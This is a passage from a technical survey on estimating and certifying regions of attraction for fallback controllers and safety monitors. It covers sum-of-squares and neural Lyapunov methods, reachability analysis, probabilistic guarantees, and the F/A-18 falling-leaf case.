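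The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of states. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the matrix Q has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. A polynomial of degree eight in eight variables gives 495 rows, a size Seiler and colleagues describe as at or near the limit of the solvers they had. They put the practical limit at roughly 8 to 10 states with cubic dynamics.

Computing time can be a problem well below that limit. For a seven-state model of the F/A-18 fighter and its flight controller, the iteration took several minutes with a quadratic V. With a V of degree four, the estimated regions were much larger, but the iteration took seven hours for one version of the controller and five for another.

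*Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) reports more recent timings for a three-state model of a wheeled vehicle. One round of alternation took about 8 seconds with multipliers of degree two and 16 with degree four. The solver needed less than 0.3 seconds in either case, so on small problems most of the time is spent outside the solver. The paper also confirms that alternation may not find the best answer and that the result depends on the starting guess. Substitutes for the sum-of-squares condition that require less computation can handle more states, but they make the estimate more conservative.

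Another approach improves V and the multiplier together by solving a series of simpler approximate problems. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) uses this approach and tests how it scales on a robot arm with a varying number of links.

If the program finds no certificate, the system may still be stable. Tedrake points out that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, and that some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. He has still found the method surprisingly effective. If one Lyapunov function exists, many similar ones usually do too, which makes it easier for the search to find one.

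### Machines that are not polynomial

The equations of real machines contain sines, cosines and tables of measured data, so an engineer has to turn them into polynomials first. For most robots this conversion can be exact. Tedrake replaces the sine and cosine of an angle θ with new variables, s and c, and adds the constraint s² + c² = 1. This substitution fails if θ itself also appears in the equations, as it does with a rotary spring or a controller that responds in proportion to the angle.

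Aircraft models usually need polynomial approximations. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted polynomials to the aerodynamic tables of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a remote-controlled airliner at 5.5% scale. They replaced the reciprocal of the airspeed with a straight line that is off by up to 9% between 30 and 60 metres per second. They call their check of the finished model heuristic, because nobody has a practical way to bound the error between a general nonlinear model and its polynomial version. The certificate therefore holds for the polynomial model and provides little information about states where the fit is poor. The checked-domain problem arises here too, and Seiler and colleagues note that parts of their F/A-18 ellipsoids extend beyond the angles for which they had fitted the data.

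Han and Huang (2022), in *Sum-of-Squares Program and Safe Learning On Maximizing the Region of Attraction*, replace each non-polynomial term with a polynomial whose error they can bound, and learn the unknown part of the dynamics from measurements. The guarantee then holds only with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of measurements and the engineer chooses δ. With δ = 0.001 and 100 measurements, this lower bound is about 90%.

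*A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026) constructs V with a separate numerical method that also works for non-polynomial systems, and uses sums of squares only to check V. A neural network can also serve as V, but it is then harder to verify that V decreases along trajectories.

Clipping is a further obstacle, and Chakraborty and colleagues say their procedure cannot handle it. We avoided this problem in the worked example because we could treat the clipped and unclipped ranges separately, each with its own polynomial.

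### Reachability from a small certified set

All of these methods become more conservative when a parameter is uncertain, because V must decrease for every possible value of that parameter. Tedrake's example is dx/dt = −x + αx³, with α anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5. With V = x², the certified region is |x| < 0.816, although the true region for α = 0.75 is |x| < 1.155.

Jäger and colleagues faced this problem with their delivery robot, whose uncertain parameter is the curvature of the path. The robot's state consists of its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The fallback steers along an arc toward a point ahead on the path. The researchers certify a small Lyapunov set that works for every curvature and then compute which other states lead into it, instead of looking for one large set.

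In the first stage, the program linearises the closed loop at sampled curvatures and solves the Lyapunov equation for each, which gives ten candidate matrices P. For each candidate, it searches for the largest ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c on which the closed loop is contracting, meaning that neighbouring trajectories approach each other in the distance defined by P. In this setting, contraction implies that V = xᵀPx decreases along trajectories.

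The program checks contraction with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of states and curvatures instead of single numbers, so a successful check covers every value in those ranges. The computed ranges are usually too wide, so when a check fails, the program halves the box of states and tries again, up to 14 times.

Contraction is a stronger requirement than a decreasing V. In the worked example, two trajectories between 0.5 and 1 both follow dx/dt = x − 1, so the gap between them grows even though both converge to zero. The first stage would therefore stop at |x| ≤ 0.5, whereas V = x² works up to |x| = 1.

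The second stage makes up for this with a reachability analysis. For each range of curvatures, the program starts with the whole state space as a single cell and computes where the fallback could take the robot from any state in the cell over the next 3.5 seconds. It accepts the cell if all the trajectories stay within 1 metre of the path and are all inside the ellipsoid at the same moment. Otherwise it splits the cell and tests the parts, down to a maximum depth of 10.

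The overestimate in a reachability computation builds up from step to step, which control engineers call the wrapping effect. Jäger and colleagues reduce it with Taylor models, which describe the reachable set by a polynomial that can follow the set's curved shape, plus a small interval that contains the remaining error.

In the worked example, the target is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the program checks 3 time units ahead. The cell from 0 to 1 fails because the fallback cannot recover from x = 1. After the first split, the cell from 0 to 0.5 passes and the one from 0.5 to 1 fails. Each further split certifies half of what is left, and after five splits the estimate is |x| ≤ 0.969. The next cell extends to 0.984. The fallback can recover from there, but it would need 3.47 time units, so the cell fails. Smaller cells could raise the estimate only to 0.975, the bound for T = 3 given earlier.

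Jäger and colleagues ran the analysis for 24 configurations of the fallback, which differed in speed and in how far ahead the robot aims. Each took about 100 minutes on a laptop, or roughly 40 hours in total. They ranked the configurations by the number of cells from which the robot recovers at every curvature in the range. The best configuration, with a desired speed of 1 metre per second, had 752 such cells, and the best at 1.5 metres per second had 664. They kept both because the faster one usually recovers sooner, though from fewer states.

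They also changed the fallback to make it easier to analyse. In the standard version, the distance to the aiming point depends on the robot's speed, which depends on the aiming point. They removed this circularity because it would have made the wrapping effect worse.

The proof assumes the fallback acts continuously, but the real robot holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The model also leaves out wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits, and wheel slip already mattered in the more realistic simulations.

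Jäger and colleagues' monitor intersects the recoverable sets, but starting inside all of them does not prove their claim that recovery is guaranteed even if the curvature changes on the way. Each set covers only recoveries in which the curvature stays within that set's range. If the path changes from one range to another partway through, the robot may by then be outside the new range's set. Proving the claim would require a reachability analysis that lets the curvature vary during the recovery.

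The method is also limited to systems with few state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 32 parts gives 1,024 cells for two variables, about a million for four and about a billion for six.

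## Estimates made with neural networks

An ellipsoid often fits a region of attraction badly. Sum-of-squares methods give better shapes, but they need polynomial models and have trouble with clipped inputs. If V is a neural network, its sublevel sets can be lopsided or non-convex, and the programs that check V can handle sines, cosines and clipping directly.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained V together with a controller and measured how much of a chosen box of states they could certify. For a three-state test system, the invariant set of a standard linear controller filled 0.12% of the box, while the set certified with their networks filled about 40%. For a cart that balances a pole, the figures were 0.19% and 5.4%. Some of this gain comes from the controller, because the two sets for each system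 were computed for different closed loops.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested how the choice of V alone affects the estimate, using two systems without a controller. On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, their verified estimate was larger than the estimates from two quadratic functions and close to the true region. Sum-of-squares optimisation does about as well on that system, so networks are mainly useful where the model is not polynomial.

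Engineers can also use neural networks to certify the region of attraction of a learned controller. A neural controller with a certified region could serve as the fallback for another neural controller. But the certificate holds only for one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the proof if they retrain the fallback.

### Training, searching and proving

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced the basic method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller together with a neural network V, the candidate Lyapunov function, and used a solver to look for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. Hu, Liu and Wang describe a recent version in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (2026).

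1. **Set up the networks.** The program subtracts each network's output at the equilibrium, so that V and the control input are exactly zero there. It then trains V to resemble a simple bowl, β|x|², as a starting point.
2. **Train on sampled states.** The training loss is the average of max(0, ε|x|² − V) and max(0, dV/dt + ε|x|²) over the samples, each with its own weight. It is zero if V is positive and falling at every sample, with a small margin set by ε.
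3. **Search for violations.** With the weights fixed, the program starts from many states and moves each one in the direction that increases the loss. Any violating state it finds joins the training data.
4. **Repeat.** Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the search finds nothing.
5. **Try to prove the conditions.** A solver called dReal checks the whole box of states, except for a small ball around the equilibrium. If it fails, it returns a small box where it could not prove them. The program samples new training states from there and goes back to step 2.

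Once the proof succeeds, any sublevel set that fits inside the checked box can serve as the estimate, provided a separate argument covers the ball.

Like Jäger and colleagues' program, the solver uses interval arithmetic. In the worked example with V = x², consider the states from 0.5 to 0.8, where the fallback gives dV/dt = 2x(x − 1). The first factor, 2x, lies between 1 and 1.6, and the second between −0.5 and −0.2. Their product lies between −0.8 and −0.2, which proves that V falls at all these states. If the computed range includes zero, the solver splits the interval and repeats the calculation.

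Other researchers use α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier. It computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer and splits the box of states where the bounds are too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check a Lyapunov condition with it. The engineer uses the program to try to prove that dV/dt is negative whenever V is between two levels, c₁ and c₂. This is equivalent to proving that at every state V is below c₁, or V is above c₂, or dV/dt is negative.

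Some methods can handle a failed proof without more training. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the verifier adjusts c₁ and c₂ as it runs so that the band between them excludes any violation it finds. The boxes it has already verified remain valid. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos cover their estimate with small squares, and when one fails they remove it along with every grid point at a higher level of V. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a procedure that enlarges the estimate after training by certifying larger sublevel sets, beyond the training domain, without changing the networks.

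### Pushing the estimate toward the true boundary

A network can satisfy the conditions on a very small set, so training must also favor larger sets. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a loss based on how many points of a 50 × 50 grid lie in the estimate, and they approximate this count with a smooth function so that the network can be trained on it.

Li and colleagues use a theorem by Zubov about a function W that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. It satisfies

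∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. For the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² satisfies this equation with Ψ = 2x², and W < 1 gives the exact region, |x| < 1. For harder systems nobody can write W down, so Li and colleagues train a network to approximate it.

The training states come from both sides of the estimate's current boundary. If all the samples are outside, the estimate can collapse toward the equilibrium, and if all are inside, nothing makes it grow. Random sampling does not give this mixture when the system has many state variables. For the cart with a pole, the final estimate filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples from the box would have been outside the estimate. The box starts small and grows to include the states that converging trajectories pass through.

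### Why a small training error proves nothing

The training loss covers only the sampled states. Suppose that in the worked example the samples are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 1.05, with their mirror images, and the proposed estimate is |x| ≤ 1.04. With V = x², V is positive and decreasing at every sample inside the estimate. At 0.95, the largest of these, dV/dt is −0.095. The training error inside the estimate is therefore zero, yet no state from 1 to 1.04 recovers. A finer grid would make the bad interval narrower, but ruling out such an interval would also require a bound on how fast dV/dt changes between samples.

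Li and colleagues trained networks for the cart-pole system without the training stage that searches for violations. In every run, all the trajectories sampled from the estimated region converged, but a search found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease, and formal verification failed. With both training stages, every run passed all three checks.

The same difficulty arose with a 12-state quadrotor moving in three dimensions. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but a longer search could often still find violations. These violations mean that there is no certified inner estimate, so a monitor that used this set would be relying on a test result. They do not prove that any state is unrecoverable, because V may be a poor Lyapunov function for a good controller.

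### The gap at the equilibrium

The solver has to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium because V and dV/dt are both zero there. In the worked example, dV/dt = −2x² for x between 0 and 0.5, so the computed range runs from −0.5 to 0, and the solver cannot prove that V strictly decreases. It can split the interval and prove the decrease on the upper half, but the range over the lower half still includes zero, however many times the solver repeats the split.

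Bechihi and Kapnopoulos close the gap by writing V as the sum of a neural part and a quadratic part, and choosing the quadratic part so that V provably decreases in a ball around the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues use a separate quadratic function derived from the linearised system. The radius of the excluded ball must be below a threshold that depends on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the radius was 0.1 and the threshold 0.83. For a magnet that levitates an iron ball, they were 0.04 and 0.062, in scaled units. Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature by taking the largest value among many sampled states, so this step is not certified, and the levitation result leaves much less room for error in the estimate.

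Other researchers prove a weaker property. Li and colleagues show that every trajectory starting in the outer set enters a small sublevel set and stays there. Wei and colleagues prove a similar result for systems under constant disturbance, which in general cannot settle exactly at the equilibrium. A monitor can still use such a proof if the small set lies inside an ellipsoid certified by another method.

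Leaving out a ball around the intended equilibrium can also hide the more basic mistake of treating a point as an equilibrium when it is not one. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which language models write certificates for a solver or proof checker to test, revisits a path-following vehicle from a 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues. The original proof left out all states within 0.1 of the intended equilibrium, but with the controller used there, the system does not stay at that point. Li and colleagues report the same fault in the 2019 method of Chang and colleagues and conclude that its convergence guarantee is unsound. Newer designs prevent this by fixing the controller's output at the equilibrium, as in the first step of the loop above.

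### How large a system can be verified

Wei and colleagues verify boxes of states by bounding how steep V can be. If its slope is at most 1 and its value at the centre of a box is 0.3, it cannot be below 0.2 within 0.1 of the centre. They also derive bounds on how sharply V can curve, which allow much larger boxes. For n state variables and a required precision δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ with slope bounds alone and as (1/δ)ⁿᐟ² with the first of the curvature bounds. For eight state variables and a precision of 0.01, these factors are 10¹⁶ and 10⁸.

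The table lists times for the main check, which tests whether V decreases. Wei and colleagues ran this check on a graphics processor.

| System | States | Property proved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | V falls outside a small ball | 0.7 seconds | Wei and colleagues |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | V falls outside a small ball | 13 seconds | Wei and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | V falls outside a small ball | 8.4 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
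| SCARA robot arm | 8 | V falls outside a small ball | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | V falls between two levels | 3.9 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | V falls between two levels | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | One sublevel set is invariant | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |

The two groups used different networks and different sets of states, so their times for the same machine can't be compared directly. Both methods are much faster than dReal on the harder problems. dReal took nearly 11 hours on Li and colleagues' Van der Pol oscillator and did not finish Wei and colleagues' cart with a pole in 4 hours.

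Li and colleagues found much larger regions than earlier methods did, but the largest gains are not certified. For the cart with a pole, the region's volume was 330 times that of the best earlier method, and the proof covers that region. For the six-state quadrotor, the volume was about 150,000 times larger, but the evidence for the full region is that a search found no violations. The 58-hour proof covers only the invariance of a smaller set.

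The largest neural-controlled system with a verified region so far appears to be a ten-state quadrotor. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained its controller in less than 10 minutes and verified that the closed loop is contracting on a box of states. Their method checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n states, or 1,024 for ten states and about a million for twenty. Trajectories could leave the box, so it is not by itself an inner estimate of the region of attraction. To get one, an engineer would have to find a ball around the equilibrium that fits inside the box, with its radius measured in the distance that shrinks along trajectories.

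Verification time depends on the size of the network as well as the number of states. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier that divides the state space into the regions on which a network is linear and checks them one by one. For a ten-state system, a V with 20 neurons had 1,024 regions, and the check took 115 seconds, compared with 740 for α,β-CROWN. A network with 80 neurons took 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN gave no conclusive result for it within two hours.

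Simplifying the model can make verification easier, but as with the polynomial aircraft models, the proof then covers only the simplified version. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a planar quadrotor whose dynamics are a small neural network, trained to imitate the physical equations without using their sines and cosines.

### When the dynamics come from measurements

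Hu and colleagues assume a known list of terms that may appear in the equations, such as x₁x₃, rather than a complete model. They work out the coefficients from measurements of the state, its rate of change and the input, using 300 measurements for the Lorenz system and 50 for the magnet. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, this gives the true coefficients. With noisy measurements, they require V to fall for every set of coefficients consistent with the data and a stated noise limit. In both cases, the certificate depends on the list including every term that matters.

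If engineers can't write such a list, they can use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the unknown part of the dynamics at each state, with an uncertainty range that narrows near the measurements. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues used this method in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2016). They start with a given V and a small set already known to be safe, and extend the set to higher levels of V as long as V falls for all dynamics within the uncertainty range. They start new experiments at the most uncertain states in the current set, from which the system should recover.

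In the worked example, suppose the equation has an unknown extra term. Between 0.5 and 1, V = x² still falls as long as this term is smaller than 1 − x. If the engineer knows only that the term is at most 0.3, the estimate can extend to 0.7. If experiments reduce the bound to 0.1, the estimate can extend to 0.9.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. This is the probability that the uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics at every state and throughout the experiments. When they do, the system recovers from every state in the estimate. Otherwise, the estimate may include a whole region of states from which the system never recovers, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 5% of recoveries fail. The probability also depends on assumptions about the noise and about how smooth the unknown part of the dynamics is, which the measurements cannot fully confirm.

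### When recovery itself is random

Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, consider systems with random disturbances, which may recover on one occasion and fail on another from the same state. They replace dV/dt with the expected rate of change of V. If this is negative throughout the set V < c, except at the equilibrium, then from a state x₀ in the set the system stays inside and converges with a probability of at least

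1 − V(x₀)/c.

Since V decreases on average, the probability that it ever rises from V(x₀) to c is at most V(x₀)/c. The theory requires the noise to be zero at the equilibrium.

This bound is restrictive. Suppose noise of strength 0.5x acts on the worked example. With V = x², the expected rate of change of V for x between 0.5 and 1 is 2.25x² − 2x, which is negative up to x = 0.889, so c = 0.79. The guaranteed probability is 80% from x = 0.4 but only 19% from x = 0.8, a state that was certified as recoverable without the noise. To guarantee 99%, the monitor would have to keep |x| below 0.089. The true probabilities may be much higher, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

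Su and colleagues tested their method on a noisy version of the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. The neural Lyapunov function gave a larger verified set than a sum-of-squares or quadratic one. But the set they aim to estimate contains every state with any positive chance of recovery. From one state outside the noise-free system's region of attraction, just over 10% of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged. A monitor should not treat such a state as recoverable, so it needs a minimum probability of recovery as well as a set.

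### A monitor that needs an estimate that is too large

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, use a neural Lyapunov function V for a different purpose. Their robots, including a four-legged one with 58 state variables, cross a map full of hazardous zones. A planner suggests a path, and the monitor chooses the next target point along it for the learned controller.

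For each possible target, the monitor computes V at the robot's current state. If V keeps falling on the way to the target, the robot stays inside the sublevel set of V at that value. The monitor draws a circle around the target that is meant to contain every position in this set, and rejects the target if the circle touches a hazard. Among the remaining targets, it picks the one with the largest circle, because small circles make the robot slow.

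The circle has to be an outer estimate to avoid collisions, because one that is too small may leave out a position where the robot hits something. In the worked example, the fallback keeps a state that starts at 0.8 within |x| ≤ 0.8. A monitor that wrongly uses |x| ≤ 0.7 would miss an obstacle at 0.75, which the state passes through on its way to zero. The set |x| ≤ 0.7 would still be safe for deciding whether a state can recover.

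Xiong and colleagues describe their circles as guaranteed supersets, but they compute the radius with a gradient search for the most distant position in the set. This search can stop at a closer position, which makes the circle too small. They store the radii in a table and always round up to the next level of V, which is the safe direction but does not correct a radius that was already too small.

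The monitor also requires V to fall along the robot's trajectories, but nobody has proved that it does. The Lyapunov conditions held in 97.06% to 99.67% of the 100,000 transitions sampled for each robot. Even so, robots using the monitor collided in only 0 to 8 of every 100 runs, depending on the robot and the map, while two other learned controllers following the same planner collided in 8 to 98.

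A certified version would therefore need a sublevel set small enough that V decreases everywhere in it, and a circle large enough to contain every position in that set.

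## Measuring how conservative an estimate is

A certificate proves that the fallback recovers from every state in the estimate, but it gives no information about the states outside. The fallback may recover from those too, or the true region of attraction may end at the edge of the estimate. The certificate alone therefore doesn't justify calling the estimate conservative or coarse, as engineers often do when they mean that the true region is much larger.

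In the worked example, the quickest certificate gave |x| ≤ 0.5. If we didn't know the true region, we could simulate the fallback from states further out. From x = 1.1, the state would diverge. The true limit is therefore between 0.5 and 1.1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of at most 2.2.

The first estimate could still be exact. To show that it is too short, we need a certificate for a larger interval. Analysing the clipped range separately gives one for |x| ≤ 0.8, so the first estimate is too short by a factor of at least 1.6, and the true factor is 2.

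With several state variables, an estimate can be more conservative in some directions than in others. Engineers choose a shape, such as the ellipsoids p(x) ≤ β used in the V-s iteration, and look for the largest β at which the ellipsoid fits inside the region of attraction. A proof that a given ellipsoid fits gives a lower bound on this β. A starting state x₀ from which the system diverges gives an upper bound, p(x₀), because every ellipsoid with β ≥ p(x₀) contains x₀.

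*Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011) calculates both bounds for two versions of the fighter's control law. The aircraft has no learned controller, but a monitor's designer would need the same calculation for the fallback controller.

### The falling leaf

The F/A-18 Hornet is a US Navy fighter whose computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In a falling leaf, the aircraft stops responding to the pilot and drops while rolling and yawing from side to side. In a master's thesis on test flights of new control software for the Hornet, Mitchell (2004) reports that this motion has a period of four to six seconds and that the aircraft typically loses 12,000 feet, occasionally as much as 24,000.

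The engineers who validated the original control law missed this mode. The Navy lost a Hornet to out-of-control flight in November 1980, during development testing, and had lost 19 more by 2004. Mitchell attributes 18 of the 20 losses to the falling leaf.

In 1990 the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, proposed that the control law should also respond to sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side, and to its rate of change. Pilots worried that this would make the aircraft less manoeuvrable. The Navy withheld its support in 1993 and focused its funding on a newer version, the Super Hornet. Engineers later adapted the Super Hornet's control software for the older aircraft. In flight tests in 2002 and 2003, pilots provoked loss of control, including through 63 tailslides, in which the aircraft points upwards until it runs out of speed and slides back. The revised software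 suppressed the falling leaf throughout the tests, and the aircraft rolled faster at high angles of attack.

The mode was hard to find partly because the standard stability checks use linearised models. These checks measure how much the strength or timing of the control signals could change before the linearised aircraft becomes unstable. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*, did this for a turn with 60 degrees of bank and some sideslip. The signals in all channels could change at once by a factor of about 3.0 under the original law and about 3.7 under the revised law. Both are well above the typical requirement of 2. These checks can't show which states the aircraft can recover from, because a stable linear model recovers from every state.

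It is less clear that a better analysis would have caught the problem. In a companion paper with the same main title, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas report that engineers often blame inaccurate aerodynamic models. The preprint of the 2011 study, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, rejects this explanation because a nonlinear simulation can reproduce the motion, and cites a lack of suitable analysis tools instead. The published version drops that argument and calls the difficulty of modelling the falling leaf a significant factor. The researchers also benefited from hindsight, since they chose a flight condition in which the falling leaf was likely.

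### Two million simulations for each control law

The full model of the aircraft has nine state variables. Chakraborty and colleagues left out the heading, which doesn't affect the others, and the speed and pitch angle, which change slowly. This left the sideslip, the angle of attack, the bank angle and three rates of rotation. The controller adds a seventh variable because it filters the yaw rate. They then approximated the equations of motion with cubic polynomials. The equilibrium is a steady turn at 350 feet per second with 35 degrees of bank.

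The ellipsoid is scaled so that at β = 1 it extends 10 degrees from the equilibrium in sideslip, 25 degrees in angle of attack and 35 degrees per second in roll rate, with similar limits for the other four variables. Each of its axes has a length proportional to √β, so its seven-dimensional volume is proportional to β³·⁵.

The initial inner bound came from the Lyapunov function of the linearised system. The V-s iteration then improved on it, using functions of degree two and degree four.

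For the outer bound, a program simulated the aircraft from random starting states on the surface of a large ellipsoid. Whenever a trajectory diverged, the program recorded the starting state, shrank the ellipsoid by reducing β by 0.5%, and continued from the new surface. It stopped after 2 million simulations for each control law. A trajectory counted as divergent only if the state went to infinity. Trajectories that end in a permanent oscillation don't recover either, so counting them too could only have tightened the bound.

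The table compares the results. The last two columns give the size of the outer ellipsoid relative to the inner one.

| Control law | Lyapunov function | Inner bound on β | Outer bound on β | Ratio of lengths | Ratio of volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From linearisation | 0.0051 | 2.298 | 21 | 1.9 billion |
| Original | Degree two | 0.892 | 2.298 | 1.61 | 27 |
| Original | Degree four | 2.006 | 2.298 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
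| Revised | From linearisation | 0.0082 | 5.895 | 27 | 10 billion |
| Revised | Degree two | 3.719 | 5.895 | 1.26 | 5.0 |
| Revised | Degree four | 4.299 | 5.895 | 1.17 | 3.0 |

The paper gives two values for the revised law's outer bound, 5.836 and 5.895. The higher value matches the starting state that the paper lists as divergent.

For the original law, the estimate from linearisation is coarse. It certifies recovery from a sideslip of only 0.7 degrees, whereas the degree-four function certifies recovery from 14 degrees. The linearisation estimate is therefore too short by a factor of at least 19.8, and the outer bound shows that the factor is at most 21.2.

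### Comparing the two control laws

Comparing two inner bounds doesn't show which region is larger, because one bound may be tighter than the other. Linearisation gives estimates of 0.0051 and 0.0082 for the two laws, but both are so far below the outer bounds that either law could have the larger region.

With functions of degree four, the inner bound for the revised law is 4.299, which is higher than the outer bound for the original law, 2.298. The largest ellipsoid of this shape that fits in the region is therefore at least 1.37 times as long under the revised law, and has at least 9 times the volume. Chakraborty and colleagues give a volume ratio of 14.3, but they calculate it from the two inner bounds, so it compares the estimates and not the regions. They credit the larger region with suppressing the falling leaf. The flight tests are consistent with this but don't show that the larger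 region is the cause.

Comparing the two kinds of bound can also expose mistakes. If a search finds a divergent starting state inside a certified set, the proof, the simulation or the record of the results must be wrong. The starting state printed for the original law looks like such a case, because with the units given in the paper it has β = 1.58, well inside the certified ellipsoid. But reading the seven numbers in the order in which the paper defines the state variables gives exactly 2.298, so the units are probably misprinted.

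The comparison also requires a proven inner bound. Lai, Cunis and Burlion (2021), in *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis*, fitted a function to 8,565 simulated trajectories of NASA's Generic Transport Model, the small airliner mentioned earlier. They tried to exclude every starting state known to diverge from the estimate, but the solver couldn't satisfy all the constraints, and 261 of the 7,225 divergent states ended up inside. The estimate is therefore too large in some places, and it may be too small in others. A monitor that used it would wrongly classify at least those 261 states as safe.

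### Small volume and large margin

For the original law, the best inner and outer bounds differ by only 7% in length. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that they have solved the problem of finding the best ellipsoid "for engineering purposes". The region of attraction may still be much larger than that ellipsoid. The search found one divergent state on the surface of the outer ellipsoid, but the aircraft may recover from most of the other states there, and from many further out.

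Different measures can give very different results for the same estimate. Suppose that the region of attraction is a rectangle 2 units wide and 20 units long, and that the estimate is a circle of radius 1 at its centre. The circle covers less than 8% of the area, so by area the estimate is very conservative. But the circle touches both long sides of the rectangle, so no larger circle with the same centre would fit, and a search could find divergent states just beyond the points of contact. If the monitor's designer relied on the other 92% of the area as a safety margin, the monitor would still have no margin at those points.

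Volume can also exaggerate how conservative an estimate is, especially when there are many state variables. If we shrink a seven-dimensional region by 10% in every direction, 48% of its volume remains. The same shrinkage in 20 dimensions leaves only 12%. The factor of 1.9 billion in the table is a factor of 21 in length, raised to the seventh power.

Volume is a reasonable rough measure of how much freedom a monitor gives the learned controller, if the controller has some use for the extra states. But to decide whether a monitor switches early enough, we need to compare how far the system can move before the fallback takes over with the shortest distance from the set the monitor tests to the edge of the region of attraction.

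The true edge is usually unknown, so the engineer needs a proven lower bound on this distance. One way to get it is to have the monitor test a smaller set than the certified one. In the worked example, a monitor that tests |x| ≤ 0.5 with a certificate for |x| ≤ 0.8 has a margin of at least 0.3. Under the original F/A-18 law, a monitor could test the ellipsoid from linearisation and rely on the degree-four certificate. If only the sideslip changed, it could then grow from 0.7 to 14 degrees before the aircraft left the certified ellipsoid.

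If the monitor tests the whole certified set, it has no proven margin, even if the engineer suspects that the estimate is coarse. An outer bound can't supply one, because it only limits how large the margin could be. For the original law, the divergent state that the search found is only 7% farther from the equilibrium than the edge of the certified ellipsoid in the same direction, so the margin in that direction is less than 7%. A tighter estimate gives the learned controller more freedom but leaves less room for a late switch.

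The distance also depends on how we scale each variable. The F/A-18 ellipsoid scales each one by its expected range in flight, so 10 degrees of sideslip count the same as 25 degrees of angle of attack. For a monitor, it makes more sense to scale each variable by how much it can change in one control period. A margin of 5 degrees may be more than enough for an angle that changes slowly, but useless for one that can change by 10 degrees between checks.

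### How well the model matches the aircraft

All the bounds in the table apply to the cubic polynomial model. Chakraborty and colleagues compared its rates of change with those of the seven-state model it approximates, using 30,000 random states for each control law, drawn from ellipsoids about as large as the outer bounds. The relative error was below 10% at 88% of the states for the original law and at about 90% for the revised one. The comparison doesn't include the error from leaving out three of the aircraft's variables, and it gives no limit on the error at the remaining states. Most whole trajectories agreed well with those of the nine-state model, but the angle of attack drifted away from the nine-state model's values if it started far from equilibrium.

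The certified ellipsoid for the revised law covers angles of attack from −32 to 72 degrees. The polynomial fit covered only about −5 to 45 degrees, and the researchers consider the underlying aerodynamic model reasonably accurate only from 0 to 60 degrees.

The polynomial model leaves out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore simulated the full model, which includes these limits, from the two divergent starting states. The aircraft recovered from both. It diverged when they multiplied the starting deviations by 1.3 for the original law and by 1.1 for the revised one, which gives outer bounds of 3.883 and 7.132.

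A separate random search on the full model ran 10,000 simulations for each law. For the original law, it found a divergent state at β = 2.154, closer to equilibrium than any failure found in the polynomial model. For the revised law, the closest failure it found was at 12.00, although the aircraft had already failed from the scaled starting state at 7.132. Because a random search can miss closer failures like this one, a wide gap between the bounds may be due to a poor search and not to a conservative estimate.

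A search can use any model that a computer can simulate, but a proof requires one that the proof method can handle. The full F/A-18 model therefore has outer bounds but no certified inner bounds. The aircraft recovered from every state that the researchers sampled inside the two certified ellipsoids, which is encouraging but not a proof. For the original law, the certified ellipsoid of the polynomial model ends at 2.006 and the nearest known failure of the full model is at 2.154, a difference of less than 4% in length. Even a modest error in the polynomial model could therefore mean that the ellipsoid contains states from which the full model fails.

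## When the prediction can be simplified or left out

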